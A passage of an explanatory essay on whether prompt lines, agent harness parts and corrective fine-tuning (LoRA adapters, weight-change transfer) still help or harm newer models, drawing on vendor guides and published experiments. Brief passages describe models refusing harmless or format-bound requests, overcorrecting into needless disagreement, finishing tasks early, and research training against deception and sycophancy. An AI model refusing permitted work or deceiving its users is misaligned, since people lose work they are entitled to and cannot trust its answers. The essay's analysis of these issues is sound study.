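The 80% figure also overstates how much guidance disappeared. Anthropic moved the instructions on verification and code review into skills, so the model still receives them when it needs them. It also moved some instructions about tools into the descriptions of those tools. Some of the removed text only repeated other instructions, because earlier models sometimes needed the repetition.

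In the interview with Willison, Wu said that Anthropic's older models still have the full prompt. This suggests that the company considers much of it necessary for those models but redundant for the newest ones. Anthropic has not published scores for an older model with the short prompt, so outsiders cannot check whether the older models still need the full one.

Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, went further and said that removing examples had been "extremely helpful" because the model was more creative than the examples it had received. That would mean the examples were harmful, not just redundant, but Shihipar gave no figures. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) describes a small experiment that shows how closely a model can stick to an example. The system prompt for Fable 5.1 includes a sample request for a birthday banner with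 a fast blue hedgehog, and a sample reply that offers a skateboarding axolotl instead. When Willison entered the same request, the model offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. The request matched the example exactly, so the experiment doesn't show that the model would offer axolotls for other banners.

OpenAI reports that in a sample of its internal coding tests on GPT-5.6, versions with shorter system prompts scored roughly 10–15% higher, used 41–66% fewer tokens and cost 33–67% less. It cautions that results will vary and advises developers to test the change on their own tasks. It also recommends keeping examples and style rules that meet a product requirement or correct a measured fault.

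These are the largest published gains from removing instructions, and they were reported by the model's maker, OpenAI. It gives two of the four scores, those for the new model with and without the extra text. It does not give the same comparison for GPT-5.5, which might have benefited just as much from a shorter prompt. OpenAI also does not say what the removed text was for. If it was mostly repetition and long tool descriptions, the result shows that clutter makes GPT-5.6 perform worse, but it does not show that old patches do.

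As some evidence against such harm, Anthropic's guide to Opus 5 says that the model performs well on existing prompts for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.8. The guide also advises deleting verification lines, but both statements can be true if most lines still work and only a few need changing. However, the Opus 4.8 prompts in Claude Code are a fairly easy test because, according to Shihipar, Anthropic had already shortened the system prompt for that model too.

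### Independent tests of old prompts on new models

Companies that build on models have less reason than the models' developers to praise a new release. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verint, which sells customer-service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. The system uses a set of documents to answer questions. The prompt instructs the model to use only those documents, return the answer in a fixed format and say when it cannot answer.

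They first ran the prompt almost unchanged on several other models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's accuracy was about 13 percentage points higher than its predecessor's on Verint's own test and eight points higher on HotpotQA, a public set of questions that require several facts. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite gained about five points on both. Two models from OpenAI could not reliably produce the required format, and Qwen3-32B could do so only after the team added examples to the prompt.

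The team then tried several ways to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite. The table shows the change in correct answers compared with the old prompt, in percentage points, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| New prompt | Verint's questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by Amazon's tool | +2.5 (−1.6 to 7.0) | −3.3 (−6.6 to −0.1) |
| Rewritten by DSPy, trained on matching words | +8.0 (3.0 to 13.7) | −0.5 (−4.0 to 3.1) |
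| Rewritten by DSPy, trained on correctness | +6.6 (1.7 to 12.2) | −2.2 (−5.9 to 1.4) |
| Key instructions in capitals | +2.6 (−2.0 to 7.6) | +1.7 (−1.1 to 4.6) |
| Capitals, plus a request for evidence | +2.0 (−2.3 to 6.5) | 0.0 (−2.7 to 2.6) |

None of the new prompts was clearly better on both tests. The prompts produced by DSPy, a program that searches for better prompts automatically, did well on Verint's questions but also made the model decline to answer more often. Putting key instructions in capitals gave the most consistent results, although OpenAI advises against that kind of emphasis for its newer models. Casey and colleagues conclude that the old prompt "generalizes surprisingly well".

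This is good evidence that an old prompt doesn't necessarily make a new model worse. It is weaker evidence about patches, because the instructions Casey and colleagues describe are mostly requirements. A customer-service product needs its answers in the right format whichever model writes them. The team also never removed individual lines, so it could have missed a few redundant or harmful ones.

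Tursio, a company whose software turns questions in ordinary English into database queries, had more trouble. Its developers had refined their prompts until OpenAI's GPT-4-32k passed every test. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports that with the same prompts, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%. Some decline was almost inevitable, because the developers had fitted the prompts to one model and a perfect score can't improve.

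The failures had the opposite cause from Cursor's, because Tursio's old prompt for picking out search conditions contained too little instruction. It gave only brief instructions and some examples, and GPT-4-32k had filled in the rest. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less, so when a user asked about a trend "over time", it could fail to sort the results by date. Tursio's developers wrote longer prompts that spelled out the format and told the model to infer missing columns, and GPT-4.1 then passed every test.

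Under the four-score test, the Tursio case provides no evidence against old patches. Tripathi and colleagues measured the old prompts on three models and the new prompts on one, but did not test any model without the instructions. They also wrote the new prompts after seeing which tests failed, so the return to 100% does not show how the prompts would perform on new questions.

### Telling a model to think step by step

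Researchers have studied one old instruction, chain-of-thought prompting, much more thoroughly than any of these. It asks a model to work through a problem in steps before it answers, often with the words "think step by step". *To CoT or Not to CoT?* combined results from more than 100 papers with new tests of 14 models on 20 sets of questions. The technique helped a great deal with mathematics and logic but much less with other tasks. On MMLU, a broad exam-style test, it made almost no difference unless the question or the model's response contained an equals sign. A team that added the instruction to every request was already paying for longer answers, though only some requests benefited.

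Developers then trained newer models to work in steps without being asked. *Large Language Models' Reasoning Stalls* (2025) infers this from the length of models' answers to plain questions and how often those answers contained reasoning. It attributes the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-4o on its tests to this change. Models have improved greatly since then, but the finding shows that a prompt patch can become redundant when the developer trains the model to do what the patch requested.

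*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) measured how much several prompting techniques helped or hurt different models. On GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompting and worked examples gave shrinking gains and sometimes made results worse. The pattern was weaker on Mistral-Large. Worked examples still helped smaller and less capable models, and the paper concludes that the older techniques can remain crucial for some new models.

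This design comes close to a full four-score test because it compares each model with and without the technique. The researchers also did not make the models they tested. But GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how the newest models respond. The paper also tests general techniques rather than instructions written to fix a particular mistake.

Khan's experiment suggests that it was still worth asking GPT-5 to work step by step. The request led by about two points on the full set of mathematics problems, and on the sample of 100, Khan recorded 99 correct answers with it and 97 without it. The doubts about which model Khan tested apply here too.

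Anthropic says that Opus 5 might decline a prompt that asks it to write out its reasoning word for word or in a fixed format. Many older prompts ask for this because it was the usual way to get a model to work in steps. A refusal would be worse than a redundant instruction, since the user would get no answer. Anthropic recommends asking for a short explanation instead.

Some prompts contain the opposite instruction, telling the model not to think, which can also cause trouble. Developers can switch off Opus 5's separate reasoning stage, but the model then occasionally leaves internal formatting marks in its answer. Anthropic says this happens more often when the prompt tells the model not to think.

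### New patches for new models

Developers add prompt lines for a new model while they remove old ones. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the system prompt before and after Anthropic moved Claude Code to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169. Anthropic replaced a requirement that answers be fewer than four lines with a remark that a concise answer is generally that short, and deleted a rule against comments in code unless the user asked for them.

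The rules for Git, the program that tracks changes to code, became stricter. The old prompt told Claude never to alter Git's settings. The new instructions also forbade it to overwrite the main copy of a project, or to run destructive commands without an explicit request. The article suggests that training had made the deleted lines unnecessary and that real accidents had prompted the new ones, but these are guesses from the text, since Anthropic did not explain the changes. The deletions may not have been final, because the lines that Anthropic said in July 2026 it had replaced included a milder rule against comments.

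The same thing happened in the Claude apps a year later. Willison found that Anthropic had added a request for brief, focused answers to the system prompt for Fable 5.1, using nearly the same text it recommends to developers who find Opus 5 too wordy. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", which users had complained about.

Another addition forbids Claude from reproducing song lyrics. Willison suspects it is connected to a lawsuit that music publishers had just brought against Anthropic. A legal rule like this can outlast many models, because the reason for it lies outside the model. But the ban on "genuinely" exists to correct a habit that the next round of training could remove. The ban would then be unnecessary in most conversations and harmful in the few where "genuinely" is the right word.

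## What happens to the program around a model when the model improves?

When a language model fixes a bug in a large program, the harness has to send it the request and the relevant files, run the commands it writes, add the results to its context, and repeat until the work is finished. Any model needs a program to open files for it. But other parts of a harness exist because of a weakness in the model. For example, a regular reminder of the goal helps only if the model would otherwise lose track of it.

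In *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026), Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic argues that every part of a harness rests on an assumption about what the model cannot do alone. Some of these assumptions are wrong from the start, and others quickly go out of date as models improve.

### One harness and three models

Rajasekaran built a harness that turns a request of one to four sentences into a working web application. It grew out of the earlier harness, which had to keep Claude Sonnet 4.5 from finishing tasks early. Compaction, the usual remedy for a full context, has the model continue from a summary of its earlier work. Sonnet 4.5 still finished early with compaction, so the earlier harness used context resets, each of which cleared the context and started a new session with notes on the state of the work and the next steps. The resets made the harness more complex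 and used extra time and tokens.

With Opus 4.5, Rajasekaran dropped the resets and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) warns that leftover workarounds like the resets can limit a model's performance, but it gives no scores comparing Opus 4.5 with and without them, so the only documented harm is their cost.

The new harness assigned three roles to separate sessions of the model. A planner expanded the request into a full specification. A generator wrote the code in sprints, one feature at a time. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and sent the generator a list of faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what the finished feature had to do.

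Rajasekaran tested this on a request for a program that makes retro video games. Opus 4.5 alone took 20 minutes and cost $9, but the characters in its games did not respond to the controls. With the full harness, it took six hours and cost $200, and the game was playable, although one wall was too high to jump over. The test compared a single run of each setup, and the person who designed the harness judged the results.

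Rajasekaran then tried to simplify the harness, first by cutting it back radically while adding some new ideas. This version could not match the original's performance, and Rajasekaran could not tell which parts the original had depended on. If three parts of a harness are useless and a fourth is essential, a team that removes all four will see performance drop and may well put all four back. Rajasekaran switched to removing one part at a time and checking the result.

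Anthropic released Opus 4.6 during this work. The table shows what became of each part.

| Part | Weakness it addressed | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Finishing early | Used | Dropped | Dropped |
| One feature at a time | Losing track of long tasks | Used | Used | Dropped |
| Planner | Attempting too little | User wrote the specification | Used | Kept |
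| Evaluator | Missing its own faults | Not yet added | After every sprint | After the whole build |

Without the planner, Opus 4.6 started building immediately and produced an application with fewer features. Most of these applications had been at the limit of Opus 4.5's ability, and the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 could build many of the same features reliably, so the evaluator became unnecessary for those, but it still helped with the harder ones. This fits the break-even calculation for patches that detect and repair faults, if each kind of task is given its own defect rate.

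For the final test, Rajasekaran asked for a music production program. The run took 3 hours and 50 minutes and cost $124.70. The planner cost only 46 cents, so removing it would have saved almost nothing. The three rounds of evaluation cost $10.39 and led to two more rounds of building, which cost $42.77. Evaluation and the resulting repairs made up 43% of the bill. Among other faults, the evaluator found that users could not drag clips along the timeline and that the record button did not record.

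The two tests involved different applications and different models, so they don't show that dropping the sprints saved $75. The article also gives no result for Opus 4.6 with sprints, so sprints might have made its work worse or only slower.

While removing old parts, Rajasekaran added instructions for building AI features into the applications. Opus 4.6 needed the instructions because its training data contained little about such a recent subject.

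### New faults in a better model

The habit of finishing early was a new fault when Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, first encountered it. In *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), Cognition explains that it rebuilt its harness because the new model worked so differently from earlier ones. The new Devin was twice as fast and did 12% better on the company's own tests. Cognition gives no score for Sonnet 4.5 in the old harness, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from the rebuilding.

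Sonnet 4.5 was the first model Cognition had seen that kept track of how much context it had left, and it consistently underestimated the amount. Cognition added reminders not to finish early, and needed them at both the beginning and the end of the prompt. It also worked well to switch on a context of a million tokens but let the model use only 200,000, so that the model never came near its apparent limit.

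Cognition and Anthropic had therefore patched the same fault in different ways, and the patches could have different effects on a model without the fault. A reset mainly wastes time and tokens. A false limit adds no time or tokens, but it could mislead a later model that plans its work sensibly around the space available. Cognition's article appeared before Opus 4.5, so it does not cover how the false limit worked on that model.

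Sonnet 4.5 also wrote notes to itself in files without being asked. Cognition hoped this would let it remove some of its own memory system, which summarised earlier work for the model. But performance fell when Cognition relied on the model's notes alone, so the memory system was still needed. The notes sometimes paraphrased the task and left out important details, and occasionally the model spent more tokens on notes than on the problem.

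Later models are probably better at summarizing their work during compaction. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% regardless of how much room Anthropic allowed for compaction. With the same setup, Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%. The newer models may also be better at searching, so the scores do not isolate the quality of their summaries. But they suggest that compaction, unlike resets, can become more useful as models improve.

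A company can leave part of this upkeep to somebody else. *Build or Adopt?* (2026) compares two harnesses for testing the screens in Volvo cars, one that Volvo maintains itself and a general-purpose one that another company maintains. With its own harness, Volvo has to revise the prompts and the control loop for each new model, which may, for example, mark a test as finished earlier or later than the old one did. With the general-purpose harness, the supplier does most of that work, but Volvo still maintains its own tools and instructions.

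### Parts that no longer suit the model

*Seeing like an agent* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an old part of Claude Code's harness that lowered quality as well as wasting money. The first version of Claude Code gave the model a to-do list, but models still often forgot what they had to do, so the harness inserted a reminder every five turns. The reminders later led better models to stick to the list when they should have changed course.

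The reminder is a workaround for models losing track of the plan. As models improved, more of the reminders presumably came when the model had not lost track of anything and was right to change the plan. Anthropic replaced the list with a tool that lets the model change and delete tasks and share them with subagents. It did not publish a measurement of the damage the reminders did.

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code now says that newer models keep track of long tasks without a written list. By default, Claude Code provides the list tools only for Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and earlier models. SciPy's developers did something similar when they applied their workaround only to faulty versions of NumPy. Claude Code also leaves the tools out for any model name it does not recognise, which makes sense if an unfamiliar name usually belongs to a new model.

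Harnesses commonly put every tool result into the model's context, so a model that needs one column of a table has to read the whole table. When Anthropic let Opus 4.6 write code to filter the results first, the model's score on BrowseComp rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. The usual design was therefore lowering the score as well as using extra tokens. Without the same comparison on an older model, we can't tell whether the design became harmful or always had been.

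Improving the model can also make a safeguard in the harness too weak. A harness often gives the model access to outside services through tokens, which are digital keys. A common precaution is to limit what each key can do, in case an attacker tricks the model into misusing it. Anthropic's engineers point out that this relies on the model being unable to do much with a limited key, an assumption that becomes less safe as models grow more capable. Their newer system keeps the keys outside the environment where the model's code runs.

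### The same harness on weaker and stronger models

Several experiments have compared how much a harness helps different models. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took as their baseline mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model little more than a command line. They first collected public results on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real programs. They then compared the baseline with OpenCode, a full commercial-style harness, in their own experiment on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro.

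Giampieri (2026), in *Cortex*, tested a narrower kind of harness, made up of four text files that Claude Code loads when relevant. The files explained the conventions of a small software project, such as reading the time only through the project's own clock module. The table shows how many percentage points each richer harness added.

| Richer harness and test | Weaker model | Gain | Stronger model | Gain |
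|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13.6 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 5.5 |
| SWE-agent, SWE-bench Verified | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6 | Claude 4 Sonnet | 4.1 |
| OpenCode, SWE-bench Pro | Qwen3-Max | about 6 | Qwen3.7-Max | 2.7 |
| Four files of conventions, Giampieri's tasks | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.7 | Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.6 |

The richer harness's gain over the minimal one shrank in every row but stayed positive, as expected of a patch that is becoming redundant. Some shrinkage is inevitable, because a better model leaves fewer failures to prevent. But OpenHands, the richer harness, also prevented a smaller share of them. With the minimal harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed 47% of the tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet failed 35%. OpenHands prevented a net 29% of these failures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 16% for Claude 4 Sonnet. For Opus 4.5, *From Question Answering to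 Task Completion* (2026) reports 77.6% with OpenHands and 76.8% with mini-SWE-agent, so the share fell to about 3%.

Giampieri also removed the four files one at a time with Sonnet 5 and found that two could be removed. One concerned the handling of money, and Sonnet 5 had passed every new task of that kind without help. Removing the file about the project's changelog, its record of changes, still caused failures. Even a more capable model cannot know every local custom unless somebody tells it or it finds the rule in the project. The fall from 66.7 points to 5.6 is probably larger than a normal update would produce, because Giampieri had designed the tasks so that Haiku would break the conventions.

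The trend reversed on ProgramBench, a more open-ended benchmark in which a model has to recreate an entire program from scratch. Only the newest models consistently did better with OpenCode. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points from OpenCode on the full set of tasks, compared with 2.7 on bug fixing. Hu and colleagues suggest that weaker models could not make use of the complex harness on such difficult tasks, and that developers may have trained newer models specifically to fix bugs.

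They also tested individual parts by adding each one alone to the minimal harness on ProgramBench. Dedicated tools for reading and editing files raised Qwen3.7-Max's score by 4.6 points. Compressing the model's context cut the number of tokens it read by 54% but lowered its score by 4.9 points, probably because it lost requirements that it needed later. Compression also lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 3.9 points. Since they tested individual parts only on these two strong models, the results do not show that compression became harmful because models improved.

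Some parts of the harness work only with a capable model. In *Harness-Zero* (2026), a second call to the same model reviews each step before the harness carries it out. Compared with an automatically improved harness without a reviewer, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score by 4 points and GPT-5.6 Sol's by 1. But it lowered the score of the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by 12 points, because the reviewer replaced two-thirds of the steps and its changes hurt more than they helped. A team that rejected such a reviewer after trying it on an old model might find it useful after a model update.

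Models of middling ability may therefore gain the most. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested harnesses that a model had revised based on earlier attempts. The largest gain on SWE-bench was 19.3 points for Qwen3-235B, 4.4 for the smaller Qwen3-32B and 2.6 for Opus 4.6. An update can move a model towards that middle range or beyond it, so a harness may help more with one new version and less with the next.

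One comparison suggests that a harness can harm a stronger model's performance. *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) tested several harnesses on scientific research tasks. With MiniMax-M2.7, a weaker model, all the harnesses scored between 56.1% and 58.1%. With Opus 4.7, a minimal harness beat Hermes Agent (64.6%) and Claude Code (62.2%). The paper suggests that elaborate harnesses can restrict a strong model. That is plausible, but the harnesses differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show which part was responsible. Opus 4.7 also scored higher in Claude Code than MiniMax-M2.7 did in any harness, so the improvement from upgrading the model would have hidden any harm from the harness.

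The choice of harness can affect cost far more than quality. Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks (*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*). For the same model, changing the harness shifted the success rate by at most eight percentage points but changed the tokens used per solved task by a factor of up to 40. A team that tracks only its success rate could therefore miss most of the added cost of an outdated harness.

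## Can corrective fine-tuning be carried over to a retrained model?

Unlike a prompt line or a harness step, corrective fine-tuning doesn't carry over to a new model by itself. If a team trained its old model to stop flattering users and then switches to a new one, somebody has to put the correction back. There are three ways to do this:

- **Copying:** the team adds the old change in weights to the new model's weights.
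- **Repeating:** the team runs the same corrective training on the new model, usually with the same examples.
- **Building in:** the developer includes the correction in the new model's main training.

Copying the old correction to the retrained model is the most like keeping a leftover workaround, because it applies a patch that the team worked out from the old model's faults. Repeating the corrective training is more like refitting a weather correction, because the new model's behaviour affects how much the training changes it. Building the correction into the new model is an upstream fix, which may leave the team with nothing to copy or repeat.

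Only people who have a model's weights can copy a change to those weights. A team that rents access to a model can at most repeat the fine-tuning, if the developer offers it for the new version.

### Copying the change in weights

Suppose fine-tuning raised one of the old model's weights from 0.50 to 0.62. The new model has 0.55 in the same place, so copying the change gives 0.67. For all the weights at once, the formula is:

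new tuned weights ≈ new base weights + (old tuned weights − old base weights)

An adapter stores the difference in brackets in a compact form. In the method that *LoRA* (2021) introduced, low-rank adaptation, the change to a weight matrix W is the product of two much thinner matrices:

ΔW = BA

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, so together they contain 65,536 numbers. For an input x, the layer used to produce Wx and now produces Wx + BAx. In effect, A measures 16 features of the input, and B turns each measurement into an adjustment to the output.

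A copied adapter works only if the new model represents the features it adjusts in the same way as the old model, and later layers respond to the adjustments as before. Both conditions are likely to hold if the developer made the new model by training the old one a little further, but unlikely if the developer trained it from scratch, because two networks can give identical answers with their internal units in a different order. The fifth unit in a layer might respond to flattery in the old model and to medical terms in the new one, so a change meant to reduce flattery would alter medical answers instead.

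*Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) addresses this problem by matching the two models' internal units before transferring the change, without further training or data. It leaves models with different numbers of layers to future work. If the layers also differ in size, the old and new matrices have different shapes and can't simply be added together.

### What happened when researchers copied a change

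In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tried the formula on two versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models. They took the change that turned raw Llama 3.0 into an assistant, Llama 3.0 Instruct, and added it to raw Llama 3.1. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of tuning added, calculated from the paper's scores.

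| Test | Llama 3.0's tuning on 3.0 | The same change copied to 3.1 | Llama 3.1's own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | +25.5 | +23.2 | +29.9 |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | +11.5 | +10.6 | +31.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | +42.1 | +46.9 | +44.1 |
| Advanced science (GPQA) | +9.2 | +10.7 | +9.4 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | −1.8 | −1.7 | +6.1 |

Llama 3.0's tuning had nearly the same effects when copied to Llama 3.1, including a slight drop in the general knowledge score. A team that relied on the copied tuning would also have missed the improvements in Meta's newer tuning, which added about 20 points in competition mathematics.

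But this experiment reveals little about patches for faults that have shrunk, because the two raw models scored within two points of each other on every test. In a more relevant experiment, Lin and colleagues trained Llama 3.0 Instruct separately on about 15,000 examples in each of three languages, then copied each change to Llama 3.1 Instruct. The results include all four scores from a multiple-choice exam on which guessing would score about 25%.

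| Language | Old model | Old model, tuned | New model | New model, copied change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 23.1 | 30.8 | 27.6 | 32.3 |
| Sinhala | 23.3 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 32.3 |
| Turkish | 30.8 | 43.2 | 27.7 | 43.2 |

The copied change still helped in Malagasy, although its benefit fell from 7.7 points to 4.7. In Turkish, the benefit grew because Llama 3.1 was worse than Llama 3.0. In Sinhala, Llama 3.1 already scored higher than the tuned version of Llama 3.0, and the copied change lowered its score by 0.7 points. That drop is too small to say confidently that the change was harmful, but it was at best unnecessary.

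The Sinhala patch mostly stopped helping on the new model, probably because it taught a skill. A model can become too brief or too argumentative, but not too good at Sinhala. If the patch had worked like subtracting 10 minutes from a delivery time, it would probably have done clear damage, since the new model had improved by more than the patch ever added. Most experiments on copying test added skills, so they provide little evidence about corrections that push a habit such as flattery in one direction.

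### A copied change that did severe damage

Lin and colleagues also found a case in which copying a fine-tuning change ruined a model's performance. The developers of OLMo 2, an open model, had published snapshots of it saved during training. Lin and colleagues treated five of these snapshots as successive versions, trained each on the same 220,000 examples of mathematical reasoning, and copied the resulting change from each version to the others. The table shows scores on school mathematics, where the fifth and final version scored 65.5 without any change.

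| Source of the change | Source version before tuning | Source version after tuning | Final version with this change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1, early in the first stage | 13.2 | 45.1 | 19.6 |
| Version 2, middle of the first stage | 19.4 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Version 3, end of the first stage | 24.4 | 60.4 | 70.3 |
| Version 4, middle of the second stage | 64.5 | 75.7 | 77.1 |
| Version 5, end of the second stage | 65.5 | 75.5 | 75.5 |

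The change from version 1 raised the score of the model it came from by 31.9 points but lowered the final version's score by 45.9 points. By the four-score test, the patch became harmful.

The old change did damage because it no longer fitted the network around it, not because the fault it corrected had disappeared. Fine-tuning the final version itself on mathematics still added 10 points. A team that saw the score collapse might conclude that the new model no longer needed the correction, when it needed a new version of the same correction.

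Lin and colleagues found that copying fine-tuning changes works best between models that are linearly connected, meaning that models on a straight line between their weights also perform well. Versions 1 to 3 formed one compatible group. Versions 4 and 5, which came after the developers switched to higher-quality data with more science and mathematics, formed another. Only the change from version 3, the last version before the switch, helped in both groups.

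The damage also depended on the test. On a set of harder competition problems, the change from version 1 lowered the final version's score only from 16.6 to 15.6. The five versions were snapshots of a single training run, in some cases hundreds of thousands of steps apart, so the differences between them may not resemble those between two releases of a commercial model.

Further training repaired the damage. Lin and colleagues took the change from version 1, added it to the final version, and then fine-tuned the result on the same mathematics examples. It scored 78.6, compared with 75.5 for the final version after fine-tuning alone. Part of this advantage may come from the extra training, because the copied change already contained one round of training on those examples.

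### Moving adapters between versions

Khan, Li and colleagues (2024) did a similar experiment in *PortLLM*, using adapters trained for seven tasks on Mistral-7B, a small open model. To imitate an update, they trained the model further on a general set of instructions and answers, then attached the old adapters to the updated model.

| Task | Old model | Old model with adapter | New model | New model with old adapter |
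|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | 66.9 | 96.0 | 82.9 | 96.1 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 83.6 | 91.0 | 87.5 | 90.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 6.4 | 34.0 | 15.2 | 41.3 |

The old adapters helped on all seven tasks, and also on the tasks that Khan and colleagues repeated with three other models and with other training data for the update. In judging film reviews, the benefit shrank as the base model improved, with the adapter adding 29 points to the old model and 13 to the new one. In another test, the researchers updated all of the model's weights instead of using an adapter for the update. The updated model scored 93.8 without the old adapter and 95.5 with it, a gain of 1.7 points.

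Khan and colleagues' mathematical explanation is weaker than their results. They compare the old adapter with one trained afresh on the new model and find the difference tiny relative to the patched model's weights, which are 79 to 194 times larger by one standard measure. But any adapter is tiny relative to the whole model. By the same reasoning, leaving the adapter out would barely matter, yet doing so would lower the new model's school mathematics score by 26 points. Comparing the difference between the two adapters with the size of an adapter would be more informative.

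A more likely explanation is that the "new" model was the old one after modest further training, so its internal features had barely changed. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), however, write in *ReLoRA* that in real services, putting an old adapter on an updated model often lowers quality. They propose a shorter round of training that starts from the old adapter.

*Heirloom* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured such a loss with a published update. It studied language models that run on a phone and learn the owner's preferences through a personal adapter. One task was to predict which of 15 tags a person would give a film, using data from 19 people who had each tagged between 92 and 251 films. The researchers moved the adapters from Qwen3-4B to a later release with the same structure and vocabulary but different weights. The adapters loaded without error, but the new model was on average 7.2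 points less accurate with them than the old model had been, and it did worse for 18 of the 19 people. It also got wrong 23% of the answers that the old pairing had got right.

These figures compare the patched product before and after the update, so they show that the adapter lost much of its value, but not necessarily that the new model would have done better without it. In the other updates studied, replacing the personal adapter with a general one lowered performance by 12 to 15 points, which is more than the copied adapter lost.

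Some updates make copying an adapter impossible. Qwen3.5, the generation after Qwen3, has fewer layers, and three-quarters of them use a different mechanism with no counterpart for some of the adapter's matrices. Its vocabulary is also 63% larger. Chen and colleagues tried a published technique, LoRASuite, on a similar change in Microsoft's Phi models. LoRASuite maps an adapter's parts onto the most similar parts of the new model, but it performed poorly in their implementation.

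If an adapter doesn't load, the team at least learns there is a problem, as with the missing PHP function. An update that keeps the model's structure the same is riskier because the old adapter appears to work.

### Repeating the corrective training

A team that has kept its examples can train a new adapter. For both Qwen upgrades, retraining on people's own labelled films raised results on the film tags more than two points above their level before the update. But by then the team may no longer have the personal data or permission to use it.

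Chen and colleagues therefore used the old personalised model as a teacher. It tagged films still stored on the phone, and the new model learned to reproduce its tags and its confidence in each one. The method kept the old accuracy on all three upgrades that changed the model's structure, and came within 1.7 points of retraining on the real labels. On one phone, it took 38 minutes and used a fifth of the battery.

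That method suits a person's taste in films, which an update doesn't change. It is less suited to correcting a fault. If the old model avoided flattery but often gave wrong dates, a new model trained on its answers could learn the wrong dates too. Ideally, the team would reuse the old model's answers only where they are better than the new model's, which requires checking both.

Training against a fault the new model doesn't have could also produce the opposite fault. Suppose a team trains a model to disagree with users more often, and this training multiplies the odds of disagreement by six in every conversation. The invented figures below cover 200 conversations, 100 in which the user is wrong and 100 in which the user is right.

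| Model | Agrees with a wrong user | Disagrees with a right user | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 5 | 45 |
| Old model, trained to disagree | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| New model | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| New model, trained to disagree | 1 | 24 | 25 |

The training improves the old model even though it makes it more argumentative. On the new model, it prevents four mistakes and causes 19.

Copying a weight change might have roughly this effect, since the size of the change is fixed. Repeating the training should do less harm because the usual method partly limits itself. If the model already gives the desired answer with probability p, each example raises that answer's score in proportion to 1 − p. When a user is wrong, the old model disagrees with probability 0.6 and the new model with probability 0.95, so the increase is eight times smaller for the new model (0.05 versus 0.4).

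The limit is only partial. If every example shows the assistant disagreeing, the small pushes all go in the same direction and can add up over a long training run. Adding examples in which the user is right and the assistant agrees would push the other way. Real examples also contain whole answers, so even a model that already disagrees appropriately will learn to imitate their wording and reasoning, which may be worse than its own if an older model wrote them. If the team instead of fixed examples uses a reward that keeps rising with every extra disagreement, the training has no natural stopping point.

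Excessive refusal is a familiar example of overshoot. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and the models sometimes also refuse harmless ones that sound similar, such as asking how to kill a frozen program. This shows that corrective training can go too far on the model it was designed for, but not what happens when a team repeats it on a model that no longer has the original fault. Likewise, training that overcorrected for too much initiative could explain why GPT-6 Astra stops to ask more often than GPT-5.6, but so could many other changes.

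There is better evidence that the same training can work on more than one model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), copies of Claude Opus 4.8 devised training methods against ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the copies had worked with. This makes it more plausible that a team can reuse a good method after an update. However, a method that works on a larger model with the same fault may still overcorrect a model that doesn't have the fault. The methods largely preserved the models' general abilities, but tests of those abilities don't usually measure needless disagreement.

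A team can test for overshoot with the usual four scores, as long as the test includes conversations in which the user is wrong and conversations in which the user is right. If it includes only the first kind, the new model's score in the table rises from 95% to 99% after training, and the patch looks useful because the test misses the 19 extra mistakes, which all occur when the user is right.

### Correcting a single fact

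Suppose a country elects a new prime minister after a model's training has ended. A team could correct the model's answer by editing a few of its weights directly, without a large set of examples. In a simplified picture, one layer of the model receives a pattern k that represents the question's subject and multiplies it by a weight matrix W. The result, Wk, carries the answer. The smallest change to the weights that produces the correct result v\* instead is:

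W′ = W + (v\* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

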